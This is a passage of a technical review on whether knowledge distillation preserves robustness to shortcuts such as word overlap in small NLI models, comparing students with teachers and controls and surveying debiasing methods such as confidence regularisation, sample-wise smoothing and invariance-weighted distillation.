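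### Comparing the student with its teacher or with a control

In *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, Stacey and Rei (2024) distilled a RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on MNLI into DistilRoBERTa. The student scored 61.8 percent on HANS, while a DistilRoBERTa fine-tuned on the labels alone scored 59.9 percent, so having a teacher added about 2 points. The teacher scored 76.6 percent, almost 15 points more than the student.

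Comparing the student with its teacher shows developers what they lose by deploying the smaller model. Isolating the effect of distillation requires comparing the student with the control instead, because RoBERTa-large is also more than four times the size of DistilRoBERTa.

Researchers sometimes draw conclusions about distillation by comparing students with their teachers instead of with control models trained without one. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, cite Stacey and Rei for the claim that current methods undermine the teacher's ability to handle out-of-distribution data. Stacey and Rei's students are less accurate than their larger teachers but slightly more accurate than their controls. Kannangara and Dutta also distilled two newer small models, from the DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen2.5 families. With ordinary distillation, both scored about 82 percent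 on MNLI and about 52 percent on HANS. Newer students can therefore still do very poorly on HANS, but the paper's main results compare distillation methods with each other, so they cannot show whether having a teacher raised or lowered the HANS scores.

A fine-tuned BERT-base relies on word overlap, but usually less than a small model does, so a student that copied it perfectly would be less biased than the control. Distillation would make the student more biased than the control only if the student relied on the shortcut more than its teacher, or if the teacher's outputs made the exceptions harder to learn.

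### Small gains from an ordinary teacher

Du and colleagues fine-tuned MiniLM with and without the soft labels of a BERT-base trained on the task. Stacey and Rei made similar comparisons with DistilRoBERTa and with BERT-Tiny, which they call TinyBERT. One way to describe the size of the benefit is the share of the distance between the control and the teacher that the student covers:

share = (student − control) / (teacher − control).

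For MiniLM on HANS, this is (53.7 − 51.4) / (59.8 − 51.4), or 27 percent. The table gives accuracy in percent and the change in the accuracy gap in points:

| Student | Teacher | Test | Control | Student | Teacher's score | Share of distance (%) | Change in accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | BERT-base | HANS | 51.4 | 53.7 | 59.8 | 27 | −2.3 |
| DistilRoBERTa | RoBERTa-large | HANS | 59.9 | 61.8 | 76.6 | 11 | −1.6 |
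| BERT-Tiny | BERT-base | SNLI, hard pairs | 57.0 | 60.0 | 80.3 | 13 | −1.0 |

In all three cases, the student did better than its control and the gap narrowed, which is evidence against the idea that distillation usually amplifies shortcuts. MiniLM's control was close to the floor on HANS, so it could hardly have scored lower, but the other two controls could have scored much lower.

Higher overall accuracy does not fully explain the improvement. MiniLM scored 83.1 percent on MNLI with or without the teacher, and DistilRoBERTa gained only 0.3 points there. BERT-Tiny gained 2.1 points on the whole SNLI test set and 3.0 on the hard pairs in it, so it must have gained less than 2.1 points on the easy ones.

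On FEVER and the paraphrase tests, a teacher helped Du and colleagues' models less consistently. They also distilled into a BERT-base while removing 40 percent of its weights (accuracy in percent):

| Test set | MiniLM, no teacher | MiniLM, teacher | Pruned BERT, no teacher | Pruned BERT, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.1 | 83.1 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| HANS | 51.4 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| FEVER | 84.2 | 83.8 | 86.4 | 86.3 |
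| FEVER, symmetric 1 | 53.4 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 58.4 |
| FEVER, symmetric 2 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 64.5 |
| QQP | 89.9 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| PAWS, Wikipedia | 46.8 | 46.7 | 46.6 | 47.3 |
| PAWS, Quora | 31.0 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 33.2 |

Nine of the ten out-of-distribution scores rose when the student had a teacher, and the tenth fell by 0.1 points. Most of the changes are too small to mean much on their own. MiniLM's gain of 3.1 points on the first symmetric FEVER set is about 22 pairs. The Quora part of PAWS has 677 pairs, so a gain of 0.8 points is five or six pairs. The consistent direction is better evidence than any single result. However, the ten results are not independent, because both students learned from the same kind of teacher on the same three tasks.

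### How well the controls match

Du and colleagues trained their students and controls for the same number of epochs. Stacey and Rei's controls are less well matched, because their students start as the same ordinary fine-tuned models that serve as controls and then train for up to ten more epochs on the teacher's probabilities. Longer training alone can improve accuracy on HANS, although Stacey and Rei used a low learning rate in this second stage.

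The BERT-Tiny control trained for only two epochs, which may have been too few. When Stacey and Rei trained BERT-Tiny on MNLI instead of SNLI, it scored 63.9 percent on the matched set before distillation and 66.7 percent after. In Bhargava and colleagues' experiments, BERT-Tiny reached 67.4 percent on MNLI after four epochs on the labels alone. Some of the improvement credited to the teacher may therefore come from the extra training.

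Stacey and Rei also filtered the teacher's outputs in a way that favours the student. They used a labelled example for distillation only if the teacher predicted the correct label or gave it a higher probability than the student did. This removed examples on which the teacher was wrong and did no better than the student, where imitation could have taught the student the teacher's mistakes. The results show that selected soft labels can help, but an unfiltered set might help less.

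Du and colleagues' experiment has neither problem, and MiniLM still gained 2.3 points on HANS. But Du and colleagues do not report the two halves of HANS separately, so MiniLM may have gained accuracy on one half and lost it on the other, as BERT-base did after longer training.

### Different ways of distilling

*How to Select One Among All?* (Li, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) compares several distillation methods using the same pair of models, RoBERTa-large and DistilRoBERTa, and tests three of the methods on HANS and PAWS.

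Annealing-KD first shows the student a flattened version of the teacher's scores and gradually restores the full differences between them. The student then trains on the annotators' labels. MATE-KD adds altered sentences. A second network replaces some of the words in a training example, choosing replacements that make the student and the teacher disagree as much as possible, and the student learns to match the teacher on the result. ComKD, the researchers' own method, combines the two. Accuracy is in percent:

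| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS, Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (teacher) | 90.2 | 78.2 | 91.5 | 43.3 |
| DistilRoBERTa, no teacher | 83.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 | 34.8 |
| DistilRoBERTa, Annealing-KD | 84.5 | 61.2 | 91.6 | 35.8 |
| DistilRoBERTa, MATE-KD | 86.3 | 63.6 | 92.0 | 38.3 |
| DistilRoBERTa, ComKD | 87.2 | 68.6 | 91.6 | 35.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that distilled students are more robust than small models fine-tuned without a teacher, but less robust than the teacher itself. They found the same order when a program replaced important words in the test sentences with synonyms. Average accuracy, weighted by dataset size, was 69.2 percent for the model without a teacher, 70.0 to 70.8 percent for the three distilled models and 72.5 percent for the teacher. However, that test measures sensitivity to wording rather than reliance on a particular shortcut.

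Annealing-KD, the only one of the three methods that adds no sentences, covers 13 percent of the distance to the teacher on HANS, close to the 11 percent that Stacey and Rei found for the same two models. ComKD covers 51 percent and narrows the accuracy gap from 25.2 to 18.6 points. We cannot attribute this to the teacher's probabilities alone, because the student also saw altered sentences and trained on MNLI for 30 epochs to match the teacher and another ten on the labels. A control would need the same sentences and the same amount of training. But the altered sentences have no human labels, so this method needs a teacher to use the extra data.

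The paraphrase results show that a method can weaken one shortcut and leave a similar one almost unchanged. ComKD gained 10 points on HANS but only 0.4 on PAWS, where MATE-KD gained 3.5. The teacher scored only 43.3 percent on PAWS, so a student could learn much less from it there.

### Distilling models trained to avoid shortcuts

The largest study of the question, *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025), reaches a less favourable conclusion. It examines distillation from teachers trained with a debiasing method. For each method, the researchers trained a large model and a small one without a teacher, then trained another small model with the same method while also distilling from the large one. They could then compare the distilled model with both its teacher and the small model trained without one.

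They used two language tasks and two image tasks:

| Training data | Task | Cue | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Inference | Overlap, negation | HANS |
| QQP | Paraphrase detection | Overlap | PAWS |
| CelebA | Whether a person has blond hair | Gender | Worst group |
| Waterbirds | Whether a bird is a land bird or a water bird | Background | Worst group |

The researchers also tested the language models on ordinary data from another source, using SNLI for inference and MRPC, a set of news paraphrases. They used four model families: BERT and T5 for language, and ResNet and ViT for images. Each family had five sizes, and a model could learn from a teacher of its own size or larger, which gives 15 pairings per family. The BERT models were BERT-Tiny, BERT-Mini (which the paper calls "Small"), BERT-Medium, BERT-base and BERT-large. The researchers trained the language models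 for five epochs, with or without a teacher, and ran every experiment with three seeds.

They tested eight debiasing methods alongside ordinary training. Several of the language methods use a product of experts, with a hypothesis-only classifier as the biased model in one version and a two-layer BERT in another. A third version applies the idea to attention weights. Another method, kernel whitening, tries to separate the robust and spurious parts of the vector that represents a sentence. The image methods include retraining only the last layer and changing how often each example appears in training.

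Cheng and colleagues found that teachers were consistently more accurate than their smaller students, both in and out of distribution. Students' predictions also matched their teachers' less well out of distribution when the teachers were the largest models. These results agree with the other studies, but they don't isolate the effect of distillation because the students are also smaller than their teachers.

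The distilled students were more accurate than the controls in distribution and about equally accurate out of distribution, so their accuracy gap was wider. On the language tasks, the students scored at most about one point above or below the controls out of distribution. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models trained without distillation are less biased. They suggest that matching the teacher's scores may introduce further spurious correlations, because even a debiased teacher keeps some of its bias. They also found that distilled models made more confident predictions, which could hurt performance on unfamiliar data.

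### Checking the averages

The paper summarises both comparisons with averages over datasets and model families. The figures below are differences in points:

| Comparison | In distribution | Out of distribution | Accuracy gap, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Control and student | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

The 12.7 in the first row does not follow from the other two numbers. If the student is 5.1 points behind its teacher in distribution and 7.3 points behind out of distribution, its accuracy gap is 7.3 − 5.1 = 2.2 points wider. For instance, a teacher scoring 85 in distribution and 65 out of distribution has a gap of 20. Its student would score 79.9 and 57.7, a gap of 22.2.

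Ignoring the sign of each difference, so that +3 and −3 average to 3, would not explain the 12.7 figure either. The difference in the gap can never be larger than the sizes of the other two differences added together, so its average could be at most 12.4, or slightly more with rounding. The paper does not explain how the averages were calculated. The 12.7 may come from a different set of runs or may be a mistake, but it should not be read as a 12.7-point loss of robustness.

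The figures in the second row do agree with each other. If distillation raised in-distribution accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy by 0.7, the gap would widen by 2.1 points, which is within rounding error of the printed 2.2. On this reading, two-thirds of the increase in the gap comes from students doing better on in-distribution test data.

The average also combines different results for language and images. In the image experiments, having a teacher lowered worst-group accuracy in 13 of the 15 pairings of teacher and student sizes, and the average loss across all 15 was about 2 points. If the overall loss is 0.7 points and the two kinds of task count equally, the language models lost very little at most and may have gained slightly. The evidence that distillation does harm therefore comes mainly from the image models.

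Even within the image results, some of the reported gaps do not match the accuracies. When the largest model taught the smallest, the student's accuracy rose 2.5 points in distribution and fell 1.9 points on the worst group. That should widen the gap by 4.4 points, but the paper reports 2.5. The figures do agree when teacher and student were the same size and all three numbers are available. The accuracies are therefore a safer guide than the gaps.

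### Whether a better teacher helps

DistilRoBERTa gained no more from its teacher, RoBERTa-large, than MiniLM gained from BERT-base, even though RoBERTa-large scored almost 17 points higher on HANS than the BERT-base used by Du and colleagues. They partly attribute the small benefit of distillation to the fine-tuned BERT-base not being robust itself, but this comparison suggests that a more robust teacher does not necessarily help its student more.

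Stacey and Rei provide a more direct test, because they gave the same students two different teachers. One was BERT-base and the other was DeBERTa, a later and more accurate relative of it. The table shows accuracy on SNLI's hard pairs in percent:

| Student | No teacher | BERT-base as teacher (80.3) | DeBERTa as teacher (84.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 57.0 | 60.0 | 59.9 |
| BERT-base | 80.3 | 80.6 | 81.3 |

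DeBERTa, the better teacher, helped BERT-base a little but made no difference to BERT-Tiny. With only two layers, BERT-Tiny may be unable to imitate whatever makes DeBERTa better on these pairs.

Cheng and colleagues also found that a larger teacher did not reliably produce a less biased student. For the smallest students under ordinary training, they report that moving from the medium to the base teacher increased the accuracy gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points, and they call the resulting model more biased. However, these numbers seem to be differences between the student's gap and the teacher's, which also increase when the teacher improves.

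Subtracting a teacher's gap between MNLI and HANS from its student's can be misleading, as Bhargava and colleagues' results for models without teachers show. In their own training program, the gap was 17.4 points for BERT-Tiny, 28.0 for BERT-Medium and 15.0 for BERT-base. Subtracting the larger model's gap from BERT-Tiny's gives −10.6 for BERT-Medium and +2.4 for BERT-base. The result differs by 13 points even though BERT-Tiny is the same model in both comparisons and learned from neither larger model.

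The same problem affects Cheng and colleagues' finding that debiasing transfers best between models of similar size, because such models tend to have similar scores even if neither has learned from the other. The comparison with the controls is more informative, and in the image experiments it supports the finding. Distillation lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 0.6 points when the teacher and student were the same size, and by 2.8 points when the teacher was larger. However, the loss did not grow steadily with the teacher's size. The smallest students lost 7.5 points with the second-largest teacher but 1.9 with the largest.

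Cheng and colleagues offer two explanations. A small student may lack the capacity to imitate a much larger teacher, which would fit their finding that the smallest students agreed with their teachers less often as the teachers got larger. The debiasing method and the distillation loss may also conflict, which would make training harder. For instance, a debiasing method might give less weight to an example that the shortcut solves, while the distillation loss still trains the student to match the teacher's high confidence on it. They did not test these explanations separately.

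### What changes inside the student

Cheng and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the networks, using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. On in-distribution data, the student's early, middle and late layers each resembled the teacher's corresponding layers, but on out-of-distribution data the resemblance was weaker in the middle and late layers.

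They suggest that this divergence explains the student's lower accuracy on such data. The divergence fits the loss of accuracy relative to the teacher, but a small model trained without a teacher might diverge as much or more. To attribute the divergence to distillation, we would need to compare the control's layers with the same teacher's. The measure also compares whole representations, so it cannot show whether the student represents overlap more strongly or word order less well.

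In a second analysis, the researchers estimated how each attention head and feed-forward layer affected the model's output score. The attention heads generally had a moderate positive effect in the teachers, but their effect was negative in the distilled students. According to the paper, distillation reversed the effect.

However, the attention heads also had a negative effect in the controls trained without a teacher, where only the final feed-forward layer had a strong positive effect. The reversal is therefore not specific to distillation, and could come from the smaller size of the students and controls. The students did rely more than the controls on the feed-forward layers as a whole. Cheng and colleagues think this may happen because the distillation loss depends only on the final scores and gives the earlier layers less guidance. They did not identify which of these components respond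 to a shortcut, so their analysis cannot show that the change made the students more biased.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as bias. Du and colleagues, Stacey and Rei, and Li and colleagues found that students did better than controls when the shortcut failed. Cheng and colleagues found little change in such cases on language tasks, but they call the students more biased because the accuracy gap widened. That gap can widen even when the student improves on both datasets. When Stacey and Rei trained BERT-Tiny on SNLI and tested it on MNLI's matched set, distillation raised accuracy from 78.3 to 80.3 percent on SNLI and from 54.2 to 55.8 percent on MNLI, while the gap grew from 24.0 to 24.5 points.

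The gap widens if a teacher improves a student only on data that resembles the training set. Part of that improvement may come from cues that work only on such data, but it could also come from better handling of ordinary examples that do not involve the shortcut. HANS is especially poor for distinguishing these explanations in small models because their scores are already near the floor. A developer who wants to know whether the student will fail more often when the cue is misleading should look at out-of-distribution accuracy first.

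The controls also differ. In the three studies with positive results, the control is a small model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Cheng and colleagues trained most of their controls with a debiasing method, which may already provide some of the benefit a teacher would bring. They therefore tested a narrower question, whether a teacher adds anything when the student is already learning to avoid shortcuts by other means, and on language tasks a teacher seems to add very little.

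Several other differences make the numbers hard to compare. Cheng and colleagues average over students as small as BERT-Tiny and teachers up to BERT-large, while the other studies use a few selected teacher-student pairs. Stacey and Rei discard some of the teacher's worst predictions, and Li and colleagues' best methods add new sentences. Cheng and colleagues also give the size of MNLI as 39,000 examples, about a tenth of its actual size. This may be a misprint, but if they trained on a sample of that size, their models had far fewer minority examples to learn from.

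Two conclusions hold despite these differences. Small students are less robust than their large teachers, and an ordinary fine-tuned teacher does not make a small language model noticeably less accurate when shortcuts fail. The teacher may raise that accuracy by 2 or 3 points, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from a few pairs of models and some controls had less training. Larger gains require something besides ordinary distillation, such as the altered sentences in ComKD or the remedies several of these researchers propose.

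The results do not rule out that a student learns some of its bias from its teacher. Soft labels could teach a student to repeat some of its teacher's mistakes and still raise its overall score by helping it with other examples. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the students' and controls' errors on the same sentences and check whether the teacher also makes the errors that only the students make.

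## Methods for keeping robustness when a model is distilled

Distilling from an ordinary fine-tuned teacher raises a small language model's accuracy by at most 2 or 3 points on examples where a shortcut fails. Researchers have tried to get larger gains by changing the teacher, its soft labels or the training data, or by making the student resemble the teacher more closely. Each method is based on a guess about why students rely on shortcuts, so its success or failure is evidence about that guess. This evidence is indirect because a method can work without removing the original cause. For instance, extra counterexamples might offset a bias that came from the teacher.

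### Starting with a less biased teacher

If students mainly copy their teachers' shortcuts, a teacher without the shortcut should produce a student without it. One common way to train such a teacher is a product of experts. The developer first trains a biased model that relies on the shortcut, such as a classifier that reads only the hypothesis. The main model then trains in combination with it, and the combined probability of label i is

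p_i = (m_i · b_i) / Σ_j (m_j · b_j),

where m is the main model's probability and b is the biased model's. Training reduces the error of the combined prediction but changes only the main model. The developer discards the biased model afterwards.

Suppose there are two labels, and the biased model gives a sentence pair with overlapping words a 0.9 probability of entailment. The main model is undecided, at 0.5, so the combined probability is 0.9. If entailment is correct, the error is only 0.1 and the main model hardly changes. If entailment is wrong, the error is 0.9. Without the biased model, the error would be 0.5 in both cases. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs where the biased model predicts the wrong label.

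Product of experts lowers accuracy on MNLI because overlap is a useful cue there and the main model relies on it less. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) found a drop of between one and two points for BERT-base.

The gains also transfer poorly. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, product of experts helped much more on HANS's overlap pairs than on its subsequence pairs. In published results that Stacey and Rei collected, a product of experts with a hypothesis-only model lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.6 points when it was trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI.

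Even with a debiased teacher, ordinary distillation on biased data can produce a biased student. In *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, Lee and Lee (2023) divided MNLI into groups by label and cue and distilled a debiased teacher in the ordinary way. The teacher scored 78.8 percent on its worst group, but the student scored only 46.2 percent. The student's small size cannot fully explain this, because a student trained with a debiasing method and no teacher did better. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that students lose part of a debiased teacher's robustness.

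### Confidence regularisation

Utama and colleagues proposed a method, confidence regularisation, that uses distillation itself to remove bias. The teacher is an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, shortcuts included, and the student is another BERT of the same size. A separate biased model, built around a known cue such as word overlap, estimates how far the cue alone gives away each training example's label. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability b, the student's target for label j is

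s_j = p_j^(1−b) / Σ_k p_k^(1−b),

where p is the teacher's probability. An exponent near 1 leaves the soft label almost unchanged, and an exponent near 0 makes it almost uniform. For a teacher that gives the three labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the targets are:

| b | Exponent | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
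| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

With confidence regularization, the student still learns from every example, but training doesn't reward it for being confident on examples that the shortcut alone can solve. Utama and colleagues reported a gain of about 7 points on HANS with no loss on MNLI. In Mendelson and Belinkov's comparison, the method improved accuracy on the non-entailed subsequence pairs slightly more than product of experts did, but accuracy remained low.

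Changing the teacher's confidence on the examples that the shortcut solves produced a student less biased than a BERT fine-tuned in the usual way, even though the teacher was an ordinary biased BERT. This is evidence against attributing a student's bias to the teacher alone.

### Smoothing the soft labels of easy examples

Du and colleagues use the same kind of formula without a model of any particular bias. They prune BERT-base to five different degrees, removing between 20 and 85 percent of its weights, and record each version's loss on every training example. If the loss varies little, they treat the example as easy. If it varies a lot, they treat the example as hard. They turn the variance v of each example into an exponent,

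d = α + (1 − α) · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min),

and raise the teacher's probabilities to the power d before rescaling them to add up to 1. On MNLI, α is 0.5, so the easiest example has an exponent of 0.5. Its soft label of (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) becomes about (0.76, 0.16, 0.08), while the hardest example keeps its original soft label.

Variance is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because an example that all five versions get equally wrong also counts as easy. But when Du and colleagues used it to divide MNLI's development set into easy and hard pairs, their division matched Gururangan and colleagues' for 82.8 percent of the pairs.

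They compared this sample-wise smoothing with several alternatives. Uniform smoothing applies an exponent of 0.9 to every example. Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the model already classifies confidently, and Just Train Twice adds weight to examples that a first model got wrong. These are MiniLM's accuracies in percent:

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER, symmetric 1 | FEVER, symmetric 2 | PAWS, Wikipedia | PAWS, Quora |
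|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 83.1 | 51.4 | 53.4 | 60.7 | 46.8 | 31.0 |
| Ordinary distillation | 83.1 | 53.7 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 46.7 | 31.8 |
| Uniform smoothing | 82.7 | 53.8 | 56.9 | 62.1 | 46.8 | 32.2 |
| Focal loss | 83.2 | 55.6 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 46.8 | 33.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 82.8 | 55.7 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 47.0 | 32.9 |
| Sample-wise smoothing | 83.7 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 47.0 | 33.4 |

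Sample-wise smoothing raised HANS accuracy from 51.4 to 57.8 percent. Ordinary distillation accounts for 2.3 points of this gain, and uniform smoothing added 0.1 more. Stacey and Rei also tried uniform smoothing on BERT-Tiny, with an exponent of 0.9, and no score changed by more than 0.05 points. A small effect is expected, because this exponent is equivalent to raising the teacher's temperature from 1 to about 1.1. Stacey and Rei did not test sample-wise smoothing, so their result does not contradict that of Du and colleagues.

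Softening the right labels matters more than softening all of them, which fits the idea that overconfident soft labels on easy examples encourage the shortcut. But focal loss and Just Train Twice, which reweight examples without softening the teacher's labels, recovered about two-thirds of the improvement on HANS. Much of the benefit there may therefore come from giving easy examples less influence. On FEVER's first symmetric set, both methods did worse than ordinary distillation, so the soft labels seem to matter more on that task.

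The smoothed MiniLM improved on MNLI's hard pairs as well as on HANS, scoring 74.9 percent on the hard pairs, compared with 73.2 without a teacher. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell by only 0.3 points. The method helped much less with paraphrases. It beat ordinary distillation by 0.3 points on the Wikipedia part of PAWS and by 1.6 points, or about 11 pairs, on the Quora part.

### Repeating the examples that the student gets wrong

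If the main problem is that the training data has too few exceptions to the shortcut, showing the student those exceptions more often should help, even with the same teacher and soft labels. Stacey and Rei tested this by fine-tuning BERT-Tiny on SNLI and treating every training example it still got wrong as a minority example. They counted each of these examples six times during distillation from BERT-base.

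They also tested a remedy for changes of genre. GPT-3, a large language model, wrote about 48,000 sentence pairs in the style of four of MNLI's genres, and the student learned from the teacher's soft labels for them. The table shows the accuracy of BERT-Tiny, trained on SNLI, in percent:

| Training method | SNLI, all | SNLI, hard | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 80.3 | 60.0 | 55.8 | 57.7 |
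| Minority upsampling | 80.3 | 65.9 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Generated examples in MNLI genres | 80.5 | 60.3 | 57.2 | 59.9 |
| Both | 80.4 | 66.0 | 56.5 | 59.0 |

Upsampling raised accuracy on SNLI's hard pairs by almost 6 points, about twice as much as the teacher had. Accuracy on the whole test set hardly changed, so the student must have become worse at the easy pairs. It also lost nearly 2 points on MNLI. The generated examples improved accuracy on MNLI but barely changed it on the hard SNLI pairs. Exceptions to a shortcut and unfamiliar genres are evidently different problems, although the combined method helped with both.

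When the researchers repeated the examples that the teacher had misclassified, rather than those the student had, accuracy on the hard pairs reached only 60.9 percent. The student's mistakes may be a better guide to what it needs to learn, and there are probably many more of them, since BERT-Tiny gets 22 percent of SNLI's test pairs wrong and BERT-base only 9 percent.

Upsampling helped a larger student much less, raising BERT-base's accuracy on the hard pairs from 81.3 to 81.6 percent when DeBERTa was the teacher. A larger model may already learn most of what it can from these examples without upsampling, which fits the earlier finding that size and pre-training help a model learn from rare exceptions.

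### New sentences for the teacher to label

Stacey and Rei also created a small set of examples aimed at word overlap. They prompted GPT-3 for a short sentence containing a given conjunction, removed the conjunction and shuffled the remaining words. GPT-3 then generated a second sentence from those words. They also used GPT-3 to help discard incoherent sentences and pairs in which both sentences meant the same thing. This left 4,695 unlabelled pairs with high overlap. The teacher supplied the soft labels, and each pair counted ten times in training.

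They used these pairs to distil RoBERTa-large (76.6 percent on HANS) into DistilRoBERTa. The last column again gives the share of the distance from control to teacher:

| Training method | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | Share of distance on HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 83.8 | 59.9 | – |
| Ordinary distillation | 84.1 | 61.8 | 11 |
| MNLI and overlap pairs | 84.3 | 65.1 | 31 |
| Minority upsampling | 84.2 | 65.9 | 36 |
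| Overlap pairs only | 81.6 | 68.3 | 50 |

The student learned far more from the teacher on sentences designed to separate word overlap from meaning. Ordinary MNLI pairs seldom separate them, so the teacher's answers on those pairs give little information about how it handles exceptions. This is some of the best evidence that the data limit what a student learns through distillation, since DistilRoBERTa evidently had the capacity to do better and its teacher had something useful to pass on.

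The comparison is uneven because the students in the last three rows learned from ensembles of models, while the ordinary student learned from one teacher. Ensembles probably explain little of the gain from upsampling, since they added only about half a point on SNLI's hard pairs, but no similar check exists for the overlap pairs. Training only on the overlap pairs lowered the MNLI score by 2.5 points compared with ordinary distillation.

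The teacher's soft labels were important when a language model generated the sentences. In the genre experiment, Stacey and Rei also trained BERT-Tiny without them, using instead the label that GPT-3 had been prompted to write each hypothesis for. Accuracy on matched MNLI fell from 54.2 to 45.6 percent because many of those labels were wrong.

Cheng and colleagues changed the data for both teacher and student. For the language tasks, they used generated sentence pairs, filtered to weaken the link between surface features and labels. For the image tasks, they used datasets with equal numbers of examples from every group. They tested this alongside two other remedies, stepwise distillation and starting the student from the teacher's weights. The table shows how far the students fell short of their teachers, in points, averaged over the language and image tasks:

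| Method | In distribution | Out of distribution | Accuracy gap, as printed | Accuracy gap, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| Stepwise distillation | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| Teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 1.8 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude from the printed gaps that all three remedies work and that better data works best. But the printed gaps, including the 12.7 for ordinary distillation, do not match the accuracy differences, and in the recalculated column better data appears to widen the gap slightly. The out-of-distribution differences are easier to trust, and better data still ranks first on them.

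Those differences do not show how accurate the students became. The teachers also trained on the new data, so a smaller gap between teacher and student could mean a better student or a worse teacher. The distilled student's out-of-distribution accuracy differed from that of a same-sized control without a teacher by 0.7 points with ordinary data and by 0.2 points with the better data, so having a teacher made almost no difference with the better data. This supports Cheng and colleagues' view that such data help every kind of training, not just distillation.

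### Distilling in steps and copying weights

Another possible cause of lost robustness is a mismatch in size between teacher and student. A two-layer model might be unable to imitate a 24-layer teacher but able to imitate one slightly larger than itself. In stepwise distillation, BERT-large teaches BERT-base, which teaches BERT-Medium, and so on down to BERT-Tiny. Cheng and colleagues found that this reduced the average out-of-distribution gap from 7.3 to 5.9 points.

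That is a modest improvement, and the student still did not clearly beat a small model trained without a teacher. Stepwise distillation also adds a risk, because an intermediate model passes on any shortcut it picks up to the next one. The averages combine the results for HANS and PAWS, so they do not show whether the improvement applies to both kinds of language task or comes mainly from the images.

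The other remedy initializes the student with the teacher's weights. A student of the same size copies all of them, and a smaller student copies the first few layers. Copying is straightforward only when the two models have the same width, but the widths of these BERT models range from 128 numbers per token in BERT-Tiny to 1,024 in BERT-large. Cheng and colleagues describe the gain as non-significant.

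Good starting weights may not be enough to keep a student robust. DistilBERT and Du and colleagues' truncated BERT both start with layers from BERT-base, yet they scored near the floor on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning. That BERT-base had not yet learned NLI, so weights from a robust fine-tuned teacher might help more, but fine-tuning on MNLI could still lead the student to rely on the shortcut.

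### Transplanting the teacher's last layer

Lee and Lee copy only the last layer, which turns the network's features into scores for the labels. They focused on this layer because of two findings by earlier researchers. Retraining it alone could make an ordinary biased model much less biased, but retraining it did not improve a model that was already debiased, which suggests that the debiased model's last layer was already good. The probing results also support focusing on the last layer, since a model can encode a shortcut without relying on it.

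The method has three steps:

1. The teacher's last layer replaces the student's and stays fixed.
2. The rest of the student learns to reproduce the vector that the teacher passes to that layer. The loss is the squared difference between the two vectors.
3. A separate biased model of the student's size marks the training examples it gets wrong, and these count more in the loss.

If the student is narrower than the teacher, a small trainable layer converts the student's vector to the length of the teacher's. Only the third step uses labels, so the developer can also train the student's features on unlabelled data from elsewhere.

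Lee and Lee tested the method on two image and two language datasets. They report that it consistently beat the other distillation and debiasing methods on the worst group. On Waterbirds, where the background is the cue, the extra weighting in the third step alone added more than 16 points.

The last layer alone cannot explain that large effect. Without the extra weighting, the student did much worse even though it already had the debiased teacher's last layer. Its features must have reflected the bias in the training images. The last layer can ignore a cue only if the features keep that cue separate from the information the layer needs. The experiment therefore suggests that the student fails to reproduce the teacher's features and that biased data make this failure worse.

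### Weighting examples by the teacher's consistency

Invariance-weighted distillation, which Kannangara and Dutta published in September 2026, addresses both the data and the teacher. It is based on the idea that a teacher should give the same answer when the wording of an example changes but its meaning does not. If the answer changes, the teacher was probably relying on the wording, and the student should follow it less closely.

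For each training example, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) writes up to five variants with the same label. On MNLI, some variants raise or lower word overlap, and others add a negation, insert irrelevant details or change the sentence structure. For the premise "The children were playing soccer in the field", the hypothesis "Kids were engaged in a sport" becomes "Young people participated in athletic activity". The teacher classifies all the variants, and D is the average difference between its probabilities for each pair of variants. The weight of the example is

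w = exp(−D / τ),

where the setting τ controls how strongly inconsistency counts. After rescaling the weights so that they average 1 in each batch, the researchers multiply each example's distillation loss by its weight. The student trains on all the variants, and the loss on the correct labels stays unweighted.

They used two pairs of models. In one, the student is the smallest DeBERTa-v3 and the teacher is a larger one, which the paper identifies as the base version in one place and the small version in another. In the other, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters teaches a version with 0.5 billion. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the variants, they also distilled on the same variants with equal weights. These are average accuracies over five runs, in percent:

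| Student | Training method | MNLI | HANS | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Ordinary distillation | 82.0 | 52.3 | 78.3 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Variants, equal weights | 85.3 | 61.0 | 80.2 |
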